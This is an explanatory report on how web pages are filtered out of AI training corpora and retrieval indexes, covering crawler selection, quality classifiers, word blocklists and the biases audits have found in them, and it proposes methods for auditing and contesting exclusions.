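# Making exclusions from AI training and retrieval data auditable and contestable

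## What is left out of AI data, and what auditing and contesting mean

A large language model learns to predict text from a large collection of documents called its training corpus. Most of these documents come from the public web, and developers discard most of what they gather before training begins. When a user asks a question, many AI products also search a store of documents, called a retrieval index, and pass what they find to the model along with the question. Developers keep sources out of this index too. In this report, an exclusion is any decision that keeps content out of a training corpus or a retrieval index. It may come from a rule, a scoring model, a person or a legal request.

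Nobody reads all the material before deciding what goes into an AI dataset. GenLaw, a group that studies generative AI and the law, says dataset makers first pick whole sources, then run automatic filters over the individual items. Testing every choice by experiment would cost too much, so developers make many of them "without much validation". Auditing means that an outsider checks what was left out and why, while contesting means that someone whose own material was left out tries to get the decision changed. Both require knowing where in the process a page can be left out.

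### One page on its way into a training corpus

A schoolteacher might keep a page of worked algebra problems on a personal website, with an email address at the bottom. Before any filter can assess the page, a crawler (a program that follows links and saves copies of what it finds) has to fetch it. The largest AI companies run their own crawlers. Almost all other developers that publish details start from Common Crawl, a small California nonprofit that has archived web pages since 2008 and offers them for free. Common Crawl supplied more than 80% of the text in the training dataset for GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI developed ChatGPT.

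Baack (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, interviewed Common Crawl's director and its main crawl engineer about how they choose pages. Since 2017 they have relied on harmonic centrality, a measure of how close a web domain lies to all the others along the links between them. In its standard form the score of a domain x is

H(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x),

summed over every other domain y, where d(y, x) is the number of links on the shortest path from y to x. A direct link adds 1, a path of two links adds 1/2, and a domain with no path to x adds nothing. Common Crawl gives the domain's score to all its pages, raises it for addresses that are new or overdue for a visit, and fills a monthly quota of about three billion pages. Its database held 25 billion addresses in August 2023. There is no fixed passing score. If only a couple of school blogs link to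 the teacher's site, the crawler may never reach it, and no one will have formed any view of the algebra.

A page that the crawler fetches can still be filtered out later. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives document counts for most of the later steps. Software first extracts the main text and discards menus and markup. This step can easily lose formulas, and the Olmo team took part of its mathematics from a separate dataset whose makers had reprocessed web pages to preserve the notation. Next, a blocklist removes spam and adult addresses, rules remove pages that are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols, and a language detector keeps only English. Together, these steps cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion.

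Rules meant to filter out garbage text can also remove mathematics. In *CuraWeb*, an account of an English corpus from the Chinese company Meituan, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that the usual rule on the ratio of alphabetic characters removed pages with formulas. They lowered its threshold, the ratio below which a page is removed, from 0.8 to 0.26. They also relaxed two other thresholds, dropped five rules and exempted mathematics, science and code pages from this stage. Their version kept 34.2 billion of 39.1 billion documents, while the conventional settings would have kept 12.7 billion. A later quality filter reduced the total to 23.2 billion, so it may have removed many of the more than 21 billion extra documents that these changes had kept.

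The Olmo team's deduplication removed 67% of its remaining documents as exact copies, then 23% of the rest as near-copies. It kept the most recently crawled version from each cluster of near-copies, so if another site copied the teacher's page last year, deduplication may keep the copy and remove the original.

A quality classifier then scores each document by how closely it resembles examples that the developers consider good. For Olmo 3, those examples included chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations from Reddit, which a terse page of algebra doesn't closely resemble.

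Harm filters work in a similar way. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a public Swiss model, describes removing the 5% of documents with the highest predicted toxicity in each of nine languages. That is a quota. It takes 5% of the German documents whether German web text is foul or mild. (The Apertus team exempted its mathematics collections, so the algebra might escape.)

Developers can remove personal data without removing the whole page. The Apertus team replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers in most of its text. The Olmo team instead deleted whole academic PDFs, based on whether a document of that type is meant for the public. This test keeps a conference paper that names its authors and their employers but removes a bank statement that contains a name and an employer. It removed 4.9% of the PDFs left at that stage.

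One of the teacher's problems may also appear in a benchmark, a standard test of what models can do. Developers delete these overlapping problems from the training data so that a good score reflects ability rather than memory. They usually find overlaps by searching for shared word sequences, but ordinary phrases can match by accident. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), another model report, mentions excessive removal at this step and a whitelist of permitted word sequences to address it.

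A page that passes every filter may still be left out in the final sampling. The Olmo team sorted its web pages into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers, then drew more heavily from the higher tiers. In the report's example, the sampling drops the bottom 40% of a topic and includes the top 5% seven times. About 9.7 billion web documents were available at this point, and 3.15 billion contributed to the final mix.

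That is roughly 1.2% of the 252.6 billion at the start. The figure exaggerates the loss of distinct content because crawls contain many copies of the same page. Li and colleagues discarded more than three-quarters of their raw documents as exact copies. A removal rate alone is therefore weak evidence of whether anything valuable was lost.

### The same page in a retrieval system

A retrieval system also begins with a crawl, often separate from the training crawl. OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect training data and OAI-SearchBot for search. A site owner such as the teacher can allow one and block the other through robots.txt, a text file that lists what crawlers may fetch. According to the trade publication PPC Land, a site that opts out of OAI-SearchBot will not appear in ChatGPT's search answers, though it may still appear as a navigational link. A third agent, ChatGPT-User, fetches a page when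 a user asks for it.

The page then has to get into the index, and Google warns site owners that it cannot guarantee to crawl, index or serve any page. The deployer, meaning the company that puts the model in front of users, may also bar certain domains or restrict a medical assistant to a list of approved sites. Ranking then picks the few documents that best fit the question. If the model receives only the first ten, a page ranked fortieth does not reach it. Finally, the answer may draw on a page without citing it, so the teacher cannot conclude from a missing link that the page was left out.

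A page can easily be in one system and missing from the other. Google says its search index holds hundreds of billions of pages, while a monthly Common Crawl holds about three billion. A page that a training filter scored as poor can still appear in a search index, since nothing requires the two systems to share a filter. The Olmo team's web data stops at the end of 2024, so a page from 2025 could reach that model only through retrieval. A page that its owner has since deleted may survive in an old crawl and go into a new corpus. Mistakes also last for different lengths of time in the two systems. OpenAI says search results can take about 24 hours to reflect a change to robots.txt, but changing the file has no effect on a model that has already been trained.

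### The grounds, and who decides

Developers exclude material for seven broad reasons, and the person who makes the decision changes with the reason.

| Ground | Typical case | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A licence forbids the use, or a rights holder demands removal | Crawler operator, dataset maker or model developer |
| Owner's opt-out | robots.txt blocks an AI crawler | The site owner asks; the crawler operator or dataset maker applies it |
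| Privacy | A document links a named person to medical or bank details | Dataset maker |
| Safety | Abusive text, or instructions for causing serious harm | Dataset maker or model developer; deployer for retrieval |
| Quality | Spam, garbled text, low classifier scores | Dataset maker; search operator for retrieval |
| Evaluation hygiene | Text overlaps with a benchmark | Model developer |
| Politics or reputation | A source embarrasses the company or angers a government | Model developer or deployer |

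Companies have the least reason to write down the last ground, and a rule that excludes an awkward source can pass as a rule about quality or safety. Stated grounds can also mislead without bad faith. Baack notes that a word list meant to filter out pornography also removed innocuous pages from LGBTQIA+ communities.

Most owners have not said what they want, so opt-outs are a less simple ground for exclusion than they appear. specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers* puts adoption of crawler-specific rules at about 13% of 668,523 sites in a September 2026 sample. Whoever sets the default decides for the rest. The Apertus team applied robots.txt files as of January 2025 to crawls going back to 2013, and treated sites with no available file as usable. This removed an estimated 8% of its English text and 4% of its text in other languages. For the next version, *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki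 and colleagues, 2026) compared two defaults on a large collection of web pages with images. Removing the domains on the team's exclusion list cut the collection by about 2%, while keeping only domains whose robots.txt files the team had on record would have cut it by about 96%.

Responsibility for exclusions is also spread out along the chain. Common Crawl's director told Baack that it is up to the downstream user to classify content. Dataset makers do this, and many developers then use a ready-made filtered version. Baack observes that the makers of the popular versions do not update their filters in response to criticism after publication. If the teacher complained to a model's developer, the developer could correctly reply that someone else removed the page years ago.

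### Who has a stake

Exclusions most obviously affect authors, who don't all want the same thing. A teacher may be glad to have their algebra lessons included, while a newspaper may want its articles left out unless someone pays. People who are written about are in a weaker position. If a site describes someone's divorce, only the site's owner can use its robots.txt file to ask crawlers to stay away. Users of the model get worse answers on subjects where filters have removed much of the material, and they cannot see what is missing.

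The public also has an interest in keeping out hazardous material, such as instructions for making a weapon. This limits how open the process can be. Publishing the removed set, meaning everything a filter took out, would be the most direct way to let authors check for mistakes. But publishing a weapons filter's removed set would give anyone access to the hazardous material, and publishing a privacy filter's would expose the people it was meant to protect.

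### Auditable and contestable

An exclusion is auditable if someone other than the decision-maker can check it against evidence that the decision-maker cannot secretly change. It is contestable if an affected person can challenge it, the decision-maker must answer with reasons, and the challenge can change the outcome.

Auditing and contesting can each exist without the other. The Apertus project publishes its dataset versions, licences and filtering code, along with documentation for the first release that follows the European Union's AI Act template. Xu and colleagues call one public spreadsheet the authoritative record of their final decisions on sources. An outsider can check a good deal with these records, although the project controls the spreadsheet and could alter it. But the records don't oblige anyone to reply to the teacher. Similarly, anyone can download and inspect Common Crawl's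 archive, but *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) still recommended that Common Crawl set up formal ways to request changes to the crawl. The paper also reports that the New York Times pressed Common Crawl to remove articles, but a newspaper that has sued OpenAI and Microsoft has leverage that a schoolteacher lacks.

The reverse case would be a company that handles complaints well but keeps its filter secret. It reads each complaint, gives reasons and restores pages it dropped by mistake. Even if every complainant were satisfied, no one outside the company could tell how many similar pages were still excluded because their authors never noticed.

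Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability more narrowly, as providing information that a person can use "as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked". They separate it from recourse, which is advice on doing better next time. Telling the teacher to add more prose so that the page passes the next filter is recourse, and it assumes the filter was right. Evidence that the filter mistook equations for gibberish would give the teacher grounds to contest the removal.

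Huang and Grote also distinguish two standards of evidence. Evidence meets the triggering standard when it shows a serious possibility of error, which is enough to start a review. It meets the overturn standard when it justifies reversing the decision. They base their definition on the triggering standard.

Their cases come from automated hiring and don't carry over neatly to training data. Rejected applicants learn that they were rejected, but no one tells the owner of a web page that it was dropped. The teacher's page also went through eight or nine decisions, while an applicant faces only one. To trigger a review, the teacher should only have to show that the page is absent, that a symbol rule probably caught it, and that the text is coherent algebra. To overturn the exclusion, someone must show that the page did not meet the stated ground and that no other ground applies, such as being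 a near-copy or containing a benchmark question. The developer has the scores and duplicate clusters that would settle this, but the teacher does not. If a company demands enough proof to overturn an exclusion before it will open a review, the teacher in practice cannot get one.

The standard for overturning an exclusion can reasonably vary with the harm a mistaken reversal could do. Wrongly restoring a page of algebra does almost no harm, so a reviewer can give its author the benefit of the doubt. Restoring a page on culturing a dangerous pathogen requires much firmer evidence, but its author needs to show no more than the algebra page's author to get a review.

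## The value judgments made in choosing what to remove

To overturn an exclusion, a reviewer has to check the page against the stated reason for excluding it. Anyone can check whether a page contains a bank account number. There is much less to check when the reason is low quality, because that usually means that a program gave the page a low score. The score depends on settings that someone chose, such as examples of good writing, the wording of a prompt, a list of forbidden words, or a cutoff. These settings determine whose writing a model learns from, even though they look like engineering details.

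### What a quality classifier measures

To train a quality classifier, developers collect two piles of text. One holds documents that they consider good, and the other is usually a random sample of the web. A training program then adjusts a weight for each word or short phrase until documents from the good pile score close to 1 and documents from the web sample score close to 0. In the simplest version, the score of a page is

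s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …,

where x₁ is how often the first word or phrase appears on the page, w₁ is its weight and b is a constant. The developers then run the classifier over the whole crawl and keep the pages that score highest.

If the two piles are the same size, an ideal classifier would give each page the score

s = p_good / (p_good + p_web),

where p_good is the probability of finding that page among text like the good pile, and p_web is the probability of finding it on the web at large. A score of 0.5 means that the page is equally typical of both. Nothing in the formula concerns truth or usefulness. It measures resemblance to the good pile. The random web sample also contains perfectly good pages, and training lowers the scores of pages like them along with the spam.

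### Which examples count as good

For GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI's filter used Wikipedia, books and web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes as examples of good text. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's description, using public substitutes for the books and the Reddit links. In their substitute for the Reddit links, 1% of the sites supplied 75% of the documents, and British and American news outlets were among the most common. Reddit's users in 2016 were 71% male, and 59% were between 18 and 29, so a fairly narrow group of people had unknowingly helped decide what the filter treated as good English.

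*DataComp-LM* (2024), usually called DCLM, uses a different set of good examples. Half of the 200,000 come from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers for training AI assistants. The rest come from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, each pairing a question with its most upvoted answer. The new set still draws on Reddit but no longer includes Wikipedia or books, probably because developers now wanted models that answer questions and so favored text that answers them.

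### Asking a model to grade pages

Developers can also describe good text in words and let a language model find it. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how this was done for a corpus called FineWeb-Edu. The developers had Meta's Llama 3 grade 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Grading the whole web this way would have cost too much, so they trained a much smaller model to imitate the grades. They rounded its scores to whole numbers and kept pages that scored 3 or higher. This removed about 91% of the tokens (words or pieces of words), leaving 1.3 trillion of the original 15 trillion.

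The prompt awards points for "key concepts relevant to school curricula" and reserves the top mark for text "devoid of any non-educational or complex content". The team aimed it at grade-school and middle-school knowledge because Llama might otherwise have favoured research abstracts. That is a sensible fix, but text now loses marks for treating a subject at an advanced level. The prompt in *Data Darwinism Part II* (2026), from other developers, defines quality quite differently, as text that is natural, informative, accurate, clean and safe. A retired miner's account of a strike could score well on those criteria and still earn only one point for educational value under the first prompt.

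*Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) adapts the school rubric to grade Hindi text, and *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) changes it only by adding information about the language. Both keep the references to "grade school", an American term, so the quality of Hindi pages is now judged partly by a rubric written for English web pages.

Penedo and colleagues tested their small model against Llama's grades, which they treated as correct. It reached an F1 score of 82%. (F1 combines the share of the model's selections that were correct with the share of correct pages it selected.) The small model therefore imitates Llama well, but Llama's grades may be poor. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) gave the same prompt to human annotators, whose grades averaged 0.77 points below those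 of a later Llama model. They tested only 100 documents, picking those whose scores changed most when the style changed, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

Developers still widely use both 2024 recipes. *GneissWeb* (2025) combines DCLM's classifier with a new one trained partly on pages that a language model had rated educational. Olmo 3's good pile of chatbot conversations and Reddit explanations closely resembles DCLM's. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz list Nemotron-CC among the prominent corpora that rely on quality classifiers, and two of the classifiers derived from it grade educational value. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) tried DCLM's examples as the good pile and, as an alternative, the top-scoring part of its own dataset. With the alternative, the judgment behind the first round of scores carries over into the next classifier.

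### Moving the threshold

Suppose that a classifier like FineWeb-Edu's gives five pages the scores below. The pages and scores are invented.

| Page | Score | Rounded | Threshold 1 | Threshold 2 | Threshold 3 | Threshold 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's encyclopedia article on photosynthesis | 4.2 | 4 | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| The schoolteacher's worked algebra problems | 2.7 | 3 | Keep | Keep | Keep | Remove |
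| Tenants' guide to fighting an eviction | 2.3 | 2 | Keep | Keep | Remove | Remove |
| Retired miner's account of a strike | 1.2 | 1 | Keep | Remove | Remove | Remove |
| Page of keywords selling phone cases | 0.3 | 0 | Remove | Remove | Remove | Remove |

At threshold 1, the filter removes only the spam, which hardly anyone would miss. Removing the eviction guide at threshold 3 needs a different justification, since nothing is wrong with the guide. The developer must believe that a larger share of school-like text will make the model better, and must have some idea of what "better" means. The algebra page survives threshold 3 by only 0.2 points, because rounding puts the real cutoff at 2.5.

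A filter can have high accuracy even if it rejects every good page. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), on an Arabic model, reports two classifiers that had high accuracy on one test set but an F1 score of zero, meaning that they correctly identified no good pages. This can happen when most pages in a test set are poor, because a classifier that rejects everything is then right most of the time.

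### Forbidden words and the amount removed with them

Google engineers built the C4 corpus to train the T5 model. They removed every page that contained any word from a public blocklist of more than 400. Shutterstock engineers had written the list to clean up autocomplete suggestions in a search box. For *9 Ways To See A Dataset* (2023), Orr interviewed one of C4's creators, who called the borrowed list "the best bad option". Nobody on the nine-person team wanted to define harmful content, and Google would not let them release a list of their own.

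The team had hoped to keep its own opinions out of the dataset, but by using Shutterstock's blocklist it adopted that company's judgments about which words to exclude from search suggestions. Wrongly blocking a word in a search box removes one suggestion, but in C4 it removed the whole page. Human reviewers often disagree with such removals. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited harm filters, including this list, in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* and report that annotators would have kept 88.5% of the flagged content.

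What triggers a removal and how much text to remove are separate choices. FineWeb masked email addresses, deleted individual lines about cookie policies, deleted whole documents that failed other rules, and blocked adult sites by their web addresses. It also adopted a C4 rule that drops any document containing a curly bracket, which is often a sign of stray program code. This rule removes 2.8% of tokens. An algebra lesson that writes the solutions to an equation as {2, 3} loses the whole page, although deleting only that line would have kept most of the lesson. Another FineWeb rule removes documents in which at least 67% of the lines are shorter than 30 characters. It catches menus and keyword lists, but it can also remove poems and worked equations because they have short lines.

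### Whose pages score low

The best-known audits tested older filters. Gururangan and colleagues collected 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools and scored them with their rebuilt GPT-3 filter. They then compared the average scores of 968 schools with census and education data. In their fitted equation, the terms for place and wealth are

−0.069 × (rural share of the county) + 0.059 × (share of adults with a degree) + 0.010 × log₂(median home value).

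Doubling home values therefore goes with a rise of only one percentage point in the average score, but the effects add up. One school might be in an entirely urban county, where 60% of local adults have degrees and the median home costs $800,000. Another might be in a county that is 80% rural, where 20% have degrees and the median home costs $100,000. The equation predicts an average score about 11 points higher for the urban school, and the difference in rural share accounts for half of that gap.

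The schools all used the same website template, so they were not a random sample. The full equation explains only 14% of the variation in scores. Subject matter made a bigger difference. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than pieces about food. The filter's scores also did not match other ideas of quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news sites scored about the same, and Pulitzer-winning poetry and drama scored below fan fiction.

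*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) examined a much broader set of writers by gathering self-descriptions from 10.3 million websites and running ten quality and language filters on another page from each site. Removing the lowest-scoring 10% of pages under the rebuilt GPT-3 filter cut 33% of home inspectors' pages and 24% of realtors'. Keeping only the top 10% retained 38% of news correspondents' pages. Many of the home inspectors' pages may have been advertisements, and the audit did not assess the quality of the removed pages. The researchers had expected organisations, which have editors, to do better than individuals, but organisations lost more pages. They also found, unexpectedly, no significant link between a country's scores and its GDP.

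Image filters have similar problems. Many of them use CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns images and captions into lists of numbers, and keep an image-caption pair if its two lists are similar enough. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) applied such a filter to 12.8 million pairs from DataComp, a research collection, and kept the top 30%. Captions that mentioned LGBTQ+ identities passed less often than captions with other identity terms. The researchers also used Amazon's face-analysis software to label about 11,000 images with a single face, and it labelled 42.1% more of them as male than as female. Among the images that passed the filter, the gap was 63.9%. Male-labelled images passed at about 1.15 times the rate of female-labelled ones, which increased the existing imbalance. Hong and colleagues call this effect exclusion amplification.

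When the researchers grouped faces by race, images in the white group passed the filter less often than those in the Black and Latino groups, but more often than those in the Asian group. All of these labels are software estimates, and some of the differences may come from websites with better captions.

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, still relies on the school-newspaper and AboutMe audits to describe bias in quality filters, though newer studies cover current corpora and classifiers. In *Data Caricatures* (2025), Deas, Vente and colleagues tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on African American Language, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar. Thirteen gave it lower scores than White Mainstream English. Of the 12 corpora they studied, FineWeb-Edu had the smallest share of documents in African American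 Language, at 0.0009%, compared with about 0.03% in a sample of FineWeb. Two of the other three filters had Wikipedia among their examples of good text, so dropping Wikipedia as the standard may not have helped writers of African American Language.

Those numbers are somewhat uncertain because software identified which texts were in African American Language. When native speakers checked examples from C4, they found features of the language in fewer than half. Many of the others were lists of search terms and artists' names, so some of the text that the filters scored low was probably junk.

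Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz ran a cleaner test of style by having a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages to read like Wikipedia. The model was told to preserve the information. Average scores rose on all three educational classifiers, and 5% to 7% of the pages, depending on the classifier, moved from below the usual threshold to above it. The model may have introduced some errors, but a better-written page with the same facts has an advantage. Neither study repeats the school-newspaper test, so neither shows whether the new classifiers also favour wealthy districts.

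### The defence from benchmarks

Developers have a good reply to the charge that they impose their own taste: they run experiments. Penedo and colleagues trained more than 70 small models to compare versions of their data, judging the results on eight benchmarks. The results sometimes contradicted the team's expectations. They had assumed that removing duplicates across all 96 crawls would help, and debating what makes good prose would probably not have shown them otherwise. But when they trained one model on the text this step had kept from a 2013 crawl and another on the text it had removed, the removed text produced the better model.

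Training on FineWeb-Edu instead of the unfiltered FineWeb also raised scores from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

But someone has to choose the benchmarks. Penedo and colleagues wanted ones on which small models score above chance, improve steadily and vary little between runs. These are good reasons to trust the measurements, but they are unrelated to who will use the model. A plain average of eight benchmarks gives each a weight of one eighth. Other uses, such as explaining an eviction notice to a tenant, get no weight unless one of the benchmarks happens to reward them.

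A filter for school-like text improves scores on school-like tests, which is not very surprising. FineWeb-Edu contains more about education and history than FineWeb does, and less about business, finance and law, entertainment, and travel. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu was also much worse at predicting tweets in African American English. The team acknowledges that it evaluated only on academic benchmarks. Even among those, it had to weigh gains on knowledge tests against results on others, such as HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. It chose threshold 3 as the best compromise.

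FineWeb removes documents in which 12% or fewer of the lines end in punctuation. The team also tested a milder rule that kept documents with no punctuated lines at all. The milder rule removed 5.82% of tokens instead of 10.14%, and the average benchmark score was 42.72 instead of 42.85. The team chose the stricter rule. The extra 4% of tokens may have been mostly menus, in which case the choice was right. If it included a lot of poetry and mathematics, a gain of 0.13 points on small test models looks like a poor reason to drop it. Someone would have to read a sample to find out, because the average score doesn't show what kind of text was removed.

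Deas and colleagues point out that benchmarks are unlikely to contain African American Language, so developers don't improve their scores by keeping it in the training data. Hong and colleagues similarly complain that DataComp judges performance mainly by image classification and retrieval, and that no one justifies this choice. Benchmark results do give developers a reason for their filters beyond their taste in prose, but they don't make the filters neutral. The filters serve people whose needs resemble the tests, including students and developers competing on those same benchmarks, while the improvement may not carry over to everyone else's uses.

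### Questions to answer before adopting a rule

A team should be able to answer these questions in writing before it runs a filter on the full corpus:

1. What does the rule actually measure, and is that the stated ground? "Unlike a popular Reddit answer" is a more honest description of some filters than "low quality". Nor can a quality filter stand in for a safety filter: *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) found that most toxic content survived the quality filters it tested.
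2. Who chose the good examples, the prompt or the word list, and for what original purpose?
3. Have people who know the material graded a sample, including pages just below the threshold? For Hindi pages, that means Hindi readers.
4. How much more text would the next milder setting have kept, and what would it have cost in benchmark scores?
5. Why remove the whole document or domain instead of the offending line?
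6. Which benchmarks decided the matter, and which of the model's intended users do they leave out?
7. Whose pages does the rule remove most often, and did anyone check whether those pages were any good?
8. What finding would make the team loosen or withdraw the rule, and who has the authority to do it?

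## Testing who and what a filter removes

Someone has to read a sample of the pages a rule removes to find out whose they are and whether the rule should have removed them. If three people each spend two minutes on every page, judging a thousand pages takes about 100 hours of work in total, and a thousand is enough whether the filter removed eighty thousand pages or eighty billion. Saving the evidence before the pipeline discards it and finding enough pages from small groups are harder than reading the sample.

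### How to run an audit

1. Keep the removed set, with every rule's verdict on every page. If it is too big to store, keep a random sample. (The early rules for *Olmo 3* removed more than 200 billion documents.) Logging only the first rule that caught a page is misleading. *From Data to Device* (2026), on a small German model, describes running the steps that remove the most data early to save computing, which makes the later steps look milder than they are.
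2. Draw one random sample from the removed set and another from the kept pages, and shuffle them together.
3. Write down the stated ground in plain words. Have several people judge each page against it without seeing the filter's verdict or each other's answers.
4. Estimate the false removals, which are removed pages that did not meet the ground, and the misses, which are kept pages that did.
5. Compare removal rates across groups of people, dialects, regions and topics, and check how much of any gap comes from false removals.

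### A worked example

Suppose a safety filter removes 8% of one million documents with 44% precision and 98% recall. Precision is the share of removed documents that met the ground for removal. Recall is the share of documents meeting that ground that the filter removed. These three percentages determine how many of the million documents the filter correctly removed, wrongly removed, correctly kept and wrongly kept.

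| | Met the ground | Did not meet it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 35,200 | 44,800 | 80,000 |
| Kept | 718 | 919,282 | 920,000 |

The filter catches nearly everything it should, but more than half of the pages it removes should have been kept. A developer could also correctly report these 44,800 wrongly removed pages as only 4.6% of all acceptable pages, which sounds much better.

To estimate the false removals without reading all 80,000 documents, an auditor needs a random sample of size

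n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²,

where p is the share being estimated, m is the margin of error and 1.96 gives 95% confidence. Nobody knows p in advance, so auditors use 0.5, which gives the largest sample. For a margin of three points, n is about 1,070. If reviewers find that 599 of those 1,070 documents did not meet the ground, the false removals make up 56% of the removed set, give or take three points, or between 42,400 and 47,200 documents.

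Misses are much harder to estimate. Only 718 of the 920,000 kept documents are misses, so a sample of 1,070 would contain fewer than one on average, and the auditor would need to read about 12,800 to expect ten. Lawyers have the same problem when software sorts documents for a lawsuit. They read a random sample of the documents the software marked irrelevant, which they call an elusion test. ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, explains in *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR* that random sampling becomes more burdensome as relevant documents become rarer. ACEDS also warns that an elusion test alone can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents the software marked relevant.

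An auditor can save work by sampling more heavily where misses are likely, such as just below the threshold, and then giving each of those documents less weight in the estimate. A language model could also grade a much larger sample, while people check a random subset of its grades.

### Where the 44% comes from

Precision depends on the filter and on how common the unwanted material is. If r is the recall, f is the share of acceptable documents that the filter removes and π is the share of all documents that meet the ground, then

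precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

In the worked example, π is about 3.6%. If the same filter ran on a corpus with half that share of unwanted material, its precision would fall from 44% to about 28%.

The 44% and 98% come from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which tested a list of 6,178 terms for removing biology text relevant to weapons. About 36% of the test documents met the ground for removal, a far higher share than on the ordinary web. When a language model judged about 75,000 web pages that the list had flagged, it classified only about 11% as in scope. At that rate, 80,000 removals would include about 71,000 false ones. The team preferred to remove too much, but offered a second-stage classifier for developers who wanted fewer false removals.

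The 98% recall figure mainly describes scientific papers and rewritten versions of them. The list had already flagged every web page in the test set, so the test could not reveal any web pages that the list missed. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) repeats the precision and recall figures without describing the test set, and calls the word list a classifier. Anyone who publishes precision and recall should also describe the test set.

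Developers can use the same method before they settle on a rule. Li and colleagues estimated each rule's precision on sampled pages to decide which rules to drop. A model labelled the pages, and people checked the labels.

### Comparing groups

A sample that is big enough for the whole removed set can be nearly useless for a small group within it. If 2% of the removed documents mention transgender people, a random sample of 1,070 will contain about 21 of them, which gives a margin of error of about 21 percentage points for that group. The auditor therefore needs to sample the group separately. For a small group, the required sample size is n / (1 + (n − 1)/N), where n is the sample size for a large set, here 1,070, and N is the number of removed documents in the group. Here N is 1,600, so the auditor needs to read about 640 documents.

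A filter's removal rates for different groups are fairer to compare on acceptable pages than on all pages. A pornography filter might remove 12% of all pages that mention lesbians and 4% of those that mention bricklayers because pornographic sites use the word "lesbians" more, so that gap alone doesn't show that the filter is unfair. But if it removes 6% of the acceptable pages about lesbians and 1% of those about bricklayers, it treats the first group worse, however much pornography there is.

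Topics need the same treatment. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers wanted to keep Russian state propaganda out of their corpus. They sorted Russian documents into 200 topic clusters and removed the clusters with keywords on geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which took out about 5% of the Russian documents. Because the rule selected documents by topic, it could easily have removed a page of advice for gay teenagers in Russia, which is hardly state propaganda. An auditor could find out how often this happened by sampling each cluster separately.

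### What the C4 word list removed

Several audits have tested the same filter, the Shutterstock word list that Google's engineers borrowed for C4. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, published versions of C4 with and without the filter, so anyone could see what it had removed. The filter cut the number of documents by about 8%, from 395 million to 365 million, but the number of tokens by 21%. The removed pages were on average more than three times as long as the surviving ones, which makes sense because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

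Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by their vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics. The remaining 69% of documents were not necessarily removed in error, because the list was also meant to catch hateful and obscene text, and nobody read the documents one by one. When the researchers read 50 removed documents mentioning "lesbian" and "gay", they judged 22% and 36% respectively to be inoffensive or non-sexual. In this small sample, most removals were correct, even for the identity terms the list removed most.

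The study found that the list removed 42% of the documents that software labelled African American English and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those labelled White-aligned English. Deas and colleagues later used the same software on C4, and their counts imply a removal rate of 37% for African American Language.

The software's labelling errors affect both studies and are most common where its confidence is highest. Native speakers found features of the language in only 23% of the texts labelled with the highest confidence, compared with 45% of those labelled with slight confidence. The removal rates therefore describe text that a program trained on tweets labels as the language. Deas and colleagues also found that the list had removed many texts that native speakers considered inappropriate or stereotyped, so speakers might have wanted some of the removals.

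*From Data to Device* describes some newer filters that remove a page only when listed words exceed a set proportion of its text, so a single swear word no longer excludes a long article.

### Flag rates and removal rates

Outsiders can usually audit only the filters that developers describe. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and sorted their harm-reduction methods into eight types. They list ten models whose reports mention no method, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3. They also found that developers tend to disclose less in newer reports than in those from a few years earlier.

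The researchers then ran seven published filters on five samples of web pages from August 2024. In each sample, they found about 128,000 mentions of people listed in Wikidata, a public database, and counted how many each filter would remove. The Shutterstock list, one of five harm filters, removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. For people from post-colonial countries and minorities, the figures were 3.0% for women and 1.6% for men. The other four harm filters each removed less than 1% of mentions in every group, usually a larger share for women than for men. The two quality filters removed between 11% and 45%, with a larger share for men than for women.

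Nobody judged whether these removals were correct. Among Western women, the occupation the harm filters removed most often was pornographic actor, so part of the gap probably comes from pages the filters were meant to catch. The experiment also covers only people notable enough to be in Wikidata.

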